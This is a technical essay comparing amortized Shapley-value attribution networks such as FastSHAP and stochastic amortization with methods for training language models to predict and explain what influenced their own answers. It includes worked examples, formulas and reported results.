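# Amortized attribution networks as a template for training language models to explain themselves

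## What do attribution networks and self-explaining models have in common?

An amortized attribution network is a neural network trained to estimate, in one pass, how much each part of an input influenced another model's output. Measuring that influence directly requires running the other model many times on altered versions of the input. Researchers have built such networks to explain models that classify images, texts and rows of tabular data. Since 2024, others have trained language models in a similar way to describe in words what influenced their own answers.

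The two lines of work use different terms. Here, the target model is the model whose behaviour needs explaining, and the explainer is the model that produces the explanation. In self-explanation, a language model generates a description of what influenced its own output, so the explainer is either the target model itself or a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrower task.

### Influence as a difference between runs

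Both lines of work rely on ablation, which means removing part of the input, running the target model again and comparing the outputs. A feature attribution scores each feature of the input, such as a word, an image patch or a patient's age, by how much it influenced the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods share this idea. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they condense the results into a score for each feature.

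Removing a feature is difficult because most models cannot accept an input with a part missing. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), for example, replaces the missing word with a neutral filler. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) averages the output over values that the missing features might have had. These two methods can give different numbers for "the output without this word", and researchers have argued over which to prefer.

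Condensing the results raises a bigger problem. Suppose a sentiment model scores how positive a text is, from 0 to 1. It gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.4 to "not", 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "not good". How much did each word contribute to the 0.1?

The simplest procedure deletes one word at a time from the full phrase. Without "good" the score is 0.4, so the effect of "good" is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Without "not" the score is 0.9, so the effect of "not" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The two effects sum to −1.1, although the full phrase scores only 0.4 lower than the empty text.

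The Shapley value avoids that mismatch. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it through a random line-up: the players arrive one by one, every order is equally likely, and each player's value is the average of what they add on arrival. One of his examples has a landowner and several landless peasants sharing a crop. The landowner's share is the average of what the land adds when its owner arrives first, second and so on down to last. For a model's input, the features are the players and the output is the crop. Two words can arrive in two orders:

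| Order of arrival | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two values sum to −0.40, exactly the change from 0.5 to 0.1.

For the general case, let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, $S$ any subset of them, and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

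$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr)$$

The difference at the end is what feature $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The weight in front of it is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the formula gives the same result as averaging over orders.

Others had applied Shapley values to models before 2017, but Lundberg and Lee gave a reason to prefer them. They considered explanations that assign each feature an effect and add up the effects, as six existing methods did. They showed that among such explanations, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the effects add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's effect doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

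"Good" therefore has a slightly positive Shapley value and a clearly negative deletion effect of −0.3, and both are correct. Someone who plans to edit the phrase needs the deletion effect, because it measures how the score changes when the word is removed. The Shapley value divides up the whole change from 0.5 to 0.1, so it also counts the case where "good" stands alone and raises the score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, but allow that the choice can depend on the use. They also point out that when several features carry the same information, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, so single deletions score them all near zero even if they matter a great deal together.

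The question "Did the word 'good' push the score up?" has no answer until someone chooses an attribution procedure, so an explainer trained on one procedure can look wrong when a researcher checks it against the other.

### What exact values cost, and what amortization does about it

Deleting features one at a time takes one run of the model per feature, plus one for the full input. The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every subset of features. Each of the $d$ features can be in or out, so there are $2^d$ subsets. If each word is a feature, two words take four runs, twenty take about a million, and a hundred take about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

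The usual workaround is to sample. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP runs the target model on a random selection of subsets and fits the scores to the results by regression. Yang and colleagues tested how repeatable these scores are on a restaurant review classifier built from BERT, an early language model. They ran KernelSHAP several times on the same reviews, changing only the random seed, and compared how the runs ranked the words. With 200 samples per review, the average rank correlation was 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 8,000 samples it rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes.

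Amortization moves much of the computation to an earlier stage, when a network is trained. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe the general choice between running a compute-heavy calculation separately for each input and training a network to predict the result. Training a network depends on similar inputs having similar answers. That seems likely for sentiment, since the same emotional words matter in many reviews.

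The network that Yang and colleagues trained returns its scores in under 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.47 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 samples. It reached high accuracy with as few as 5,000 training reviews. But their method for producing the training scores takes about 184 seconds per review, so scoring 5,000 reviews takes roughly 255 hours on a single graphics processor. Every new target model also needs its own training set. The network's scores no longer vary with a sampling seed, but this stability doesn't make them correct.

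### The shared scheme

When language models are asked why they gave an answer, their replies tend to sound plausible but often fail to match what drove the answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions with a line such as "Hint: A" added at the end, balanced so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. Before it was trained to explain itself, the model predicted only 8.6% of the time that its answer would change without the hint.

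The hint is a cue, which is a part of the prompt that researchers remove or change to test its influence. To answer the question, the model has to make a counterfactual prediction, which means saying whether and how a stated edit to the prompt would change the output.

Li and colleagues then trained the model to do better, using a procedure with the same outline as the one for restaurant reviews. In both, an experiment on the target model produces a label, and the explainer learns to predict it without running the experiment.

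| Step | Attribution network for reviews | Self-explanation of a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT sentiment classifier | Qwen3-8B |
| Experiment | Run the review many times with different words masked | Run the question with the hint and without it |
| Label | One Shapley estimate per word | Whether the answer changes, and to what |
| Explainer | A second BERT-based network | A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B |
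| Output for a new case | A row of numbers | A short statement |

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) doesn't fit this outline exactly, because it trains its network directly on the target model's outputs for partly masked inputs, without first computing explanations to use as labels. Its training signal still comes from experiments on the target model. In all of these cases, no person writes the explanations, and how convincing an explanation sounds doesn't affect the training signal.

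The label for the hint is a single-deletion effect, like the −0.3 for "good". The most similar attribution network is therefore CXPlain, a 2019 method, rather than a Shapley network. Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe CXPlain's explainer as learning from the effects of removing one feature at a time. Like other single-deletion effects, the hint label should miss influence that is duplicated elsewhere in the input. If a prompt contained the same hint twice, deleting either copy alone might change nothing, and the correct label for each copy would then be "no change".

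### Where the two could come apart

Few papers on attribution networks or self-explaining models compare the two at length. Li and colleagues relate their work to research on chain-of-thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), the internal mechanisms of networks, and introspection. Covert, Kim and colleagues discuss amortization in physics, engineering and several branches of machine learning. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) comes closest because it places separate explainer networks and self-explaining models on the same scale.

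The analogy still needs testing, but if it holds, what researchers have learned about attribution networks, including how they fail on unfamiliar inputs, should help predict how self-explaining models behave. Four differences could make it fail: what form the explanation takes, which model produces it, how stable the target is, and what range of causes an explanation can name.

An attribution network outputs one number per feature, so its error against the label is easy to measure, whereas a self-explaining model outputs a sentence. Li and colleagues chose to train their explainer to predict whether the answer changes and what the new answer is, rather than a numerical effect, which would leave out the new answer. However, Shapley values must add up to the total change in the output, which provides a check on the whole set of scores. Sentences like "the hint changed my answer" can't be checked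 this way, and readers may also believe them because they are well written.

The explainer in *FastSHAP* is a separate network, whereas a model that explains itself starts out with the target's weights. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes one camp of researchers who train external models to explain a base model's hidden states, which are its internal activations. Belinda Li places explainers on a scale from models designed quite differently from the target to the target itself. She argues for moving towards the target itself because of privileged access, a model's ability to explain itself better than another model trained on the same data about it. Nothing in the work on attribution networks predicts such an advantage, so the analogy offers little guidance on this point.

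Training an attribution network doesn't change the target model, so the labels stay correct throughout training. But training a model to explain itself changes the model, and its answers may shift so that the labels no longer describe it accurately. Belinda Li lists this among the field's open problems. Li and colleagues avoid it by keeping the original model as the target and training only the explainer, though they concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also takes its labels from the frozen initial model and keeps them fixed throughout training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) measures whether the trained model's explanations better fit the original model or the trained one.

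Attribution also scores only the items on a list given in advance, such as the words of a review. In counterfactual prediction the list has a single entry, because the question names the edit. That limits how much computation amortization can save. Computing the Shapley value of a word in a long review exactly would take an astronomical number of runs, while measuring the effect of one hint takes two. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore treats yes-or-no counterfactual prediction as not useful in itself, since one could run the edited prompt instead, and uses the task as a controlled way to measure how much a model can learn from such training.

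Users would more often want open-ended self-explanation, where the model says why it did something without being given a candidate cause. Such an answer could mention an influence the reader had never suspected. This kind of explanation is also the furthest from feature attribution, because there is no finite set of features to remove in turn. An experiment can test a cause the model names, but it cannot show that the model has named every cause.

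## How is a network trained to predict attributions?

There are two main ways to train an attribution network. CXPlain runs the full attribution computation on thousands of inputs, then fits a network to the results. FastSHAP trains the network without precomputed attributions. Much of the later work builds on one of these methods.

### Fitting a network to precomputed attributions

Yang and colleagues used precomputed attributions in 2023. Their target models were the restaurant review classifier and a second BERT classifier for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

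The labels were Shapley values estimated by permutation sampling. This method unmasks the words of a text one at a time in a random order, measures how much each word changes the classifier's score for its predicted answer, and averages those changes over several orders. Yang and colleagues used 25 orders per text. Each order takes about one run of the classifier per word, so a 100-word review needs about 2,500 runs. They labelled 25,000 reviews this way and took ready-made labels for 9,815 MNLI pairs from a public collection.

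The explainer is a BERT network with one extra layer. BERT turns each word into a vector $e_i$ that depends on the surrounding text, and the extra layer turns that vector into a score, $\hat\phi_i = We_i + b$. For a text of $L$ words with labels $\phi_i$, training minimizes the squared error

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\bigr)^2$$

The explainer is trained by ordinary regression on attribution labels. The target model is not used once the labels exist, and the explainer scores every word of a new text in a single run.

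Yang and colleagues then compared several methods with the 25-order reference on held-out texts. The figures are rank correlations:

| Method | Reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Explainer network | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Reference method, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last row gives a rough upper limit for the scores, since the reference is itself an estimate. The network beat KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples on reviews, but only modestly beat KernelSHAP with 200 on MNLI. Yang and colleagues cite MNLI's smaller training set as a reason. Another may be that a word's importance in one MNLI sentence depends on the other sentence, so there are fewer patterns to reuse than with the emotional words in reviews.

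Another way to judge the network is by how many random orders permutation sampling needs to match its accuracy. The number is about three on reviews, where three orders reached a correlation of 0.60, and about two on MNLI, where two orders reached 0.41. That is a modest amount of information about any one text, but the network provides it without running the target model. Yang and colleagues also tried starting from the network's scores and adding a few orders for each text. With two added orders, the correlation on reviews was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. With five, it was 0.71 compared with 0.69, so starting from the network's scores helped much less. They suggest that the extra sampling finds important words that the network misses, such as rare ones.

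### FastSHAP: training without attributions

Jethani and colleagues had avoided the cost of labels two years earlier by using a different description of the Shapley value. Suppose we want to predict the target model's output for every subset of features by adding up one fixed number per feature. Usually no set of numbers fits every subset. Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the Shapley values are the best compromise, provided that the fit is exact for the full input and that the errors on the other subsets carry particular weights:

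$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{0<|S|<d} p(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in D}\phi_i=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$$

$$p(S)\ \propto\ \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

For the phrase "not good", the only subsets in the sum are "not" alone and "good" alone, with equal weight. Without the constraint, the best fit would be −0.1 for "not" and +0.4 for "good", which is how far each word on its own moves the score from 0.5. Those add up to +0.3, but the full phrase changes the score by −0.4. The smallest correction that closes the gap of −0.7 subtracts 0.35 from each word's value, giving −0.45 and +0.05, the same Shapley values as before.

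KernelSHAP solves this problem afresh for every input, using a sample of subsets. FastSHAP replaces the unknown numbers $\phi_i$ with the outputs of a network and averages the error over all training inputs $x$ and classes $y$. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p(S)}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

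One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input, a class and a random subset $S$ of the features.
2. Run the explainer on the whole input to get one score per feature, and adjust the scores so that they add up to the total change in the output.
3. Find the output with only the features in $S$ visible, and subtract the output with nothing visible.
4. Compare that difference with the sum of the scores for the features in $S$, and change the explainer's weights to reduce the squared gap.

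A single step provides little information about any one feature. If $S$ contains only "good", the step pulls that word's score towards +0.4, which is far from its Shapley value. Steps with other subsets pull in other directions, and the scores settle where the weighted squared error is lowest. Jethani and colleagues proved that a network that minimizes this loss outputs exact Shapley values for practically all inputs from the training distribution. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a network flexible enough to represent the answer. It guarantees nothing for inputs outside the training distribution.

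Step 3 requires a model that accepts inputs with features missing. By default, FastSHAP uses a surrogate, a second network that takes a masked input and learns to reproduce the target model's output for the full input. Because the hidden features are unavailable to the surrogate, its best possible output is the average of the target's predictions over all inputs that share the visible features. The surrogate needs only one run per subset, whereas Lundberg and Lee's method averages over many substitute values for the hidden features.

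The surrogate also affects what the scores mean. If two medical measurements always rise and fall together and the target uses only one of them, the surrogate can infer either from the other, and both get credit. The scores then describe the information each feature carries about the output, which may differ from how the target uses that feature. FastSHAP also works with other ways of removing features, and on a bank marketing dataset Jethani and colleagues found a similar computational advantage with all three they tried.

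The adjustment in step 2 measures how far the scores are from the required total and divides the difference equally among the features:

$$\phi_i^{\text{adj}}=\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(D)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in D}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

The adjustment moves the scores to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. The true Shapley values also satisfy it, so by Pythagoras's theorem the adjustment never moves the scores further from them. On census data, the average distance from the reference was 0.050 without the adjustment, 0.041 when it was applied only after training, and 0.023 when it was also applied during training.

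Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, measuring its accuracy against KernelSHAP run to convergence. On three of these datasets, the original KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per input to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP prediction. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500.

For images, the FastSHAP paper divided each picture into 196 regions, too many for a converged reference, so it measured how often a classifier kept its original answer as regions were removed in order of importance. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the average over the whole removal was 0.51 for FastSHAP and 0.61 for KernelSHAP with the same surrogate, where lower is better. When regions were added to an empty image, most important first, KernelSHAP did slightly better, at 0.82 against 0.79. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about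 2.4 seconds after roughly two and a half hours of training, while KernelSHAP with the surrogate took almost ten hours.

### How bad can the labels be?

These early methods needed either accurate labels, which take a lot of computation to produce, or a loss that works only for Shapley values. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert et al., 2024) showed that accurate labels are often unnecessary, because a network can learn from very rough ones as long as their errors are random.

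"Good" in "not good" is again a convenient example. Suppose we label it from a single random order. The label is then −0.3 or +0.4, each half the time, and it is never close to the Shapley value of +0.05. A network that predicts $p$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac12(p+0.3)^2+\tfrac12(p-0.4)^2=(p-0.05)^2+0.1225$$

The best prediction is exactly 0.05. The remaining 0.1225 comes from the randomness of the labels, and nothing the network does can change it.

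Now suppose we label "good" with its deletion effect, which is always −0.3. This label has the same squared error against the Shapley value, $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. But the error is the same every time, so a network trained on this label learns to predict −0.3, and more data only brings its prediction closer to −0.3.

The general result has the same structure. Let $a(x)$ be the correct attribution for input $x$, and $\tilde a(x)$ a cheap random estimate of it. The noise $N$ is the average squared distance between an estimate and the estimator's own mean, and the bias $B$ is the average squared distance between that mean and the correct attribution:

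$$N=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\tilde a(x)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a(x)\mid x]\bigr\|^2,\qquad B=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|a(x)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a(x)\mid x]\bigr\|^2$$

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network's squared error against the correct attributions, which nobody can afford to measure, and $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ for its squared error against the cheap labels. Covert and colleagues proved that

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}-\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2\ \le\ \mathcal{L}\ \le\ \Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}+\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2$$

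When there is no bias, both ends equal $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N$, so reducing the error on the approximate labels reduces the true error by the same amount. When there is bias, a network that fits the labels as well as possible reaches $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}=N$, and its true error is exactly $B$.

For a linear model, Covert and colleagues derived an upper bound on the remaining error that grows with the noise and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so noisier labels require longer training. The noise has to average out across inputs, because each training example had only one noisy label. A flexible network could memorize the noise instead, so Covert and colleagues chose the version of the network that did best on separate validation images.

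To test the theory, the researchers trained an explainer for an ImageNette classifier, again with 196 regions per image. The explainer started from the classifier's weights, which made training faster and more stable. Each of about 9,500 training images had one KernelSHAP label, computed from 512 samples in the setting that used the least compute. For reference values, they ran KernelSHAP with a million samples on 100 images.

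The network's predictions were clearly closer to the reference than the labels used to train it were. Across the label qualities tested, its average error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. When trained on 512-sample labels, it matched KernelSHAP with about 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times as many as each label used. The network's predictions were also more accurate than such labels for images outside the training set. With equal total computation, the network had lower error than KernelSHAP at every dataset size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images. In that comparison, KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the network's labels used 2,257 to leave computation for training.

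SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator, provides the clearest support for the theory. Its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators that Covert and colleagues compared. Choosing it for that reason would have been a mistake, because networks trained on its labels did worse than the labels themselves on all four accuracy measures.

Low squared error can also be misleading when the scale of the attributions varies widely between images. Covert and colleagues also trained networks on Banzhaf values and LIME, two attribution methods related to the Shapley value. Their scores are tiny for most images and large for a few, so a network can reduce its squared error by getting the few right and predicting almost zero for the rest. The networks had lower squared error than the labels they were trained on, but ranked the features less accurately. Shapley values largely avoid this problem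 because they must add up to the change in the output, which keeps their scale fairly consistent between images.

The theory covers numerical scores and squared error, so it doesn't transfer directly to explanations in words, but it suggests where problems could arise. Suppose a language model randomly answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, whether or not it sees a hint. One run with the hint and one without would give different answers 42% of the time. Labels made by comparing such pairs would regularly indicate an influence that doesn't exist, and collecting more labels wouldn't help. Averaging several runs under each condition, or always taking the most likely answer, would avoid this bias.

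### Comparing the two methods

The evidence on which method is more accurate is mixed. When Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to text, it reached rank correlations of only 0.18 on reviews and 0.23 on MNLI. These low scores mostly reflect the hardware, because memory limits forced them to train on one text at a time with 32 masked versions of each. Training was also unstable and took three days.

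Alkhatib and Boström ran a more direct comparison on ten tabular datasets in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*. They trained their explainer on converged KernelSHAP labels, gave it the target model's prediction as an extra input, and replaced squared error with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of scores and ignores their magnitude. The explainer's scores had a higher rank correlation with the reference than FastSHAP's on all ten datasets, by 0.14 on average. With 15% of the training data, the explainer still roughly matched FastSHAP.

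Only part of that lead came from the labels. When Alkhatib and Boström replaced cosine similarity with squared error and kept everything else the same, the average lead fell to about 0.06. On one dataset the correlation dropped from 0.72 to 0.21, almost the same as FastSHAP's 0.20. Much of the improvement therefore came from the loss function, which suits a test of ranking. But cosine similarity leaves the size of the scores undetermined, and they no longer have to add up to a particular total. Converged labels also take far more computation than FastSHAP's training signal.

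Covert and colleagues compared FastSHAP with fitting to labels on ImageNette using equal computation. The two methods had similar errors at every budget, with FastSHAP slightly ahead at the largest. On this evidence, the choice between them matters less than how much computation goes into the training signal and whether that signal is biased. The practical advantage of fitting to labels is that it works for any quantity that has an unbiased estimator.

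### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several later papers extend FastSHAP's approach to new kinds of explanation. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) scores the examples a model was trained on instead of the features of its input. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes an extension that adds scores for groups of features. For example, "not good" could get −0.1 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.7 for the pair, which shows that the words interact more clearly than two Shapley values would. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) covers models whose input is a function sampled on a grid, and trains one explainer that works at different grid resolutions.

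*GRAIL* (2026) explains models of time series such as heart recordings. Its first explainer had no information about where in the recording a signal occurred, and it learned to output the average attribution for everything. Adding the position as an input fixed this. The proof for FastSHAP assumes a sufficiently flexible network, and a network without that flexibility can fail in this way.

Researchers also use amortization to compare Shapley methods. These methods usually differ in both their definitions and their approximation algorithms, so it is hard to tell which difference makes two explanations disagree. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortization to hold the computation constant and compare only the definitions.

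Other work changes the source of the training signal. *DeepFaith* (2025) collects explanations from several existing methods, removes near-duplicates, filters the rest with ten measures of how well they match the model's behaviour, and trains on what is left. By the reasoning above, the network will learn any error that the ten measures consistently let through. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) and *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) go further and build the attributions into the predictor, which has its own risks.

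*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) trains an explainer without a reference method. The explainer gives each feature a probability of staying visible. Training draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the target model on the masked inputs, and uses reinforcement learning to favour masks that keep the score for the predicted class high with few features visible. FastSHAP's goal is to predict Shapley values, but its loss contains no labels from SHAP, so the paper's criticism that it relies on such labels isn't quite accurate. Pan and colleagues' scores are probabilities rather than Shapley values, so they can't be negative and can't show that a word like "not" pushed the output down.

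Their results depend on the amount of training data. With 50,000 images for each method, accuracy fell faster with their method than with FastSHAP when they masked the most important regions first (an average of 0.36 against 0.46, where lower is better). FastSHAP was slightly ahead when they masked the least important regions first (0.71 against 0.69, where higher is better). Their method was ahead on both tests when trained on 1.3 million images, but they found FastSHAP too slow to train on that many.

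*ExplainerPFN* (2026) departs furthest from the original scheme. It trains on a large number of synthetic tasks with SHAP labels. For a real dataset, it needs only the inputs and the target model's predictions, and it never runs the target on an altered input. It returns the most likely attribution for data and predictions like these. Two models that make identical predictions on a dataset would therefore get identical explanations, even if masking a feature affected them differently. This may be the only option for someone with no access to the model, but it lacks the experiments on the target that ground the other methods' attributions in the model's behavior.

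For language models, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) learns one number per attention head instead of training a second network. Attention heads are components that each assign weights to the earlier words when the model produces the next one. Averaging those weights gives unreliable attributions, so the method uses ablations to learn how much each head should count, and then combines the weights accordingly for new texts. It performs about as well as methods that need many ablations per text. Using it to remove the less important parts of the context in question answering also improved the answers. The output is still a score for each earlier word, and it is computed from the target model's internal activity as well as its input.

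## How is a language model trained to say what influenced it?

A language model explains itself in text, so training it to do so requires either example explanations or a way to score the explanations it generates. People can't simply write the examples, because nobody knows in advance what influenced a given answer.

Researchers have found four ways around this. They rerun the model without part of the prompt, turn attribution scores into short explanations, use attribution scores to rank explanations the model has already generated, or train known preferences into the model and then ask it about them. All the scores below come from new cases of the kind used in training.

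### Rerunning the model without a cue

The hint experiment by Li and colleagues is the simplest case. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks who the first US president was, and option A is George Washington. The prompt ends with "Hint: The answer is B". The training example takes four steps to build:

1. Run the target model on the question with the hint. It answers B.
2. Run it on the question without the hint. It answers A.
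3. Compare the answers. They differ, so the label is "The most likely output would change to Answer: A."
4. Show the explainer the question with the hint, ask how the answer would change if the hint were removed, and train it to produce the label.

If the target had answered A both times, the label would have been "The output would remain unchanged from Answer: A."

The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. For a question $q$ and a label made of the tokens (words or parts of words) $e_1,\dots,e_T$, it is

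$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(e_t\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to each token. Most of the wording is the same in every label, so the explainer soon learns it. After that, the loss depends on two choices: "change" or "remain unchanged", and the letter. If the explainer gives "change" a probability of 0.8 and then gives A a probability of 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.8-\ln 0.9\approx 0.33$. If it gives "change" only 0.1, that choice alone costs 2.3.

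Li and colleagues built 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test examples for each target model. The table shows how well two models predicted their own behaviour before and after training:

| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole explanation correct | 8.9% | 83.4% | 8.1% | 63.8% |
| Change or no change (F1) | 44.4 | 87.0 | 33.4 | 74.2 |
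| Letter correct | 35.3% | 90.6% | 15.5% | 75.3% |

F1 combines the share of predictions of a class that are right with the share of real cases of that class that the model finds. The figures here average F1 over the two classes, "change" and "no change". Always answering "change" would score about 40 for Qwen3-8B.

The untrained Qwen3-8B, which rarely predicted a change, gave the right letter for 96.4% of the answers that stayed the same but only 10.3% of those that changed.

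The trained model's 83.4% is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues wanted a roughly even split between changed and unchanged answers, but the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in about two thirds of cases. They chose the hinted letter at random from four, so about a quarter of the hints should have matched the answer the model would have given without the hint. The remaining hints must then have changed the answer about nine times in ten. An explainer could therefore correctly predict whether the answer changed roughly 92% of the time by working out its answer without the hint and predicting a change whenever the hint names another letter.

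For Llama-3.1-8B, the hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question" and changed only 37% of answers. The same rule would be right about 62% of the time for this model, so the explainer has to learn which hints the model follows. That probably explains part of the gap between the two models.

Li and colleagues used the same loss for experiments inside the network. They ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. The explainer received the inserted activations as part of its input. After training, it got 64.0% of these explanations completely right, up from 5.0%.

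*Introspective Coupling* adds a second term to the loss that penalizes the model for drifting from its original answers while it learns to explain them.

### Beyond planted hints

An explainer trained on planted hints learns about only one kind of influence. *Would this change your answer?* instead uses influences that occur naturally in conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags an unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

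In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses explaining some code. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The training question describes an edit like this one and asks whether it would change the behaviour. The label is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. Edits with effects between these thresholds aren't used.

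The edits labelled "no" are harder to dismiss than random edits, because the investigator chose each one as worth testing. The labels come from the reruns, so they don't depend on the investigator's judgement.

To save money, the training data uses 10 responses per prompt instead of 30, which makes the labels noisier. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 10 responses before the edit and 10 after, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 50 percentage points about 4% of the time. With 30 before and 30 after, this would almost never happen.

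Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on such questions about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on held-out investigations and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations.

### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

A model may correctly answer a question about a particular cue but still omit that cue when asked to explain its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tests models on both tasks. The experiments add a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", to the prompt rather than removing text from it.

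For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the question includes the word "secretly", it answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Adding the word changed the answer, so the label is "yes".

Cheah and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict these yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy. They balanced the data so that half the additions changed the answer. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual influence on the test set:

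| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| User opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

With balanced labels and errors spread evenly over both classes, a correlation of 0.54 means about 77% correct answers, and 0.66 means about 83%.

But when the researchers asked these trained models to explain their answers, the models often failed to mention the influences they could detect. Many replies were generic, such as saying that the word did not affect the decision. This is less surprising given that the loss rewards the right "yes" or "no" and doesn't score explanations.

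Cheah and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the explanations. The model generates 16 explanations for each prompt, and a program checks whether each one mentions the added word or opinion. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an addition that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each explanation's reward $r_i$ with the others for the same prompt:

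$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes explanations with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose "secretly" changed the answer and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. Those four each have an $A_i$ of +1.73, and the other twelve each have −0.58. If none of the 16 mention it, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This could be a problem for influences that a model almost never mentions unprompted.

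After this training, random words had a correlation between influencing the answer and appearing in the explanation of 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For user opinions, the paper gives 0.664 and 0.607, the same as its figures for yes-or-no training. That would be a strange coincidence, so these two numbers need checking.

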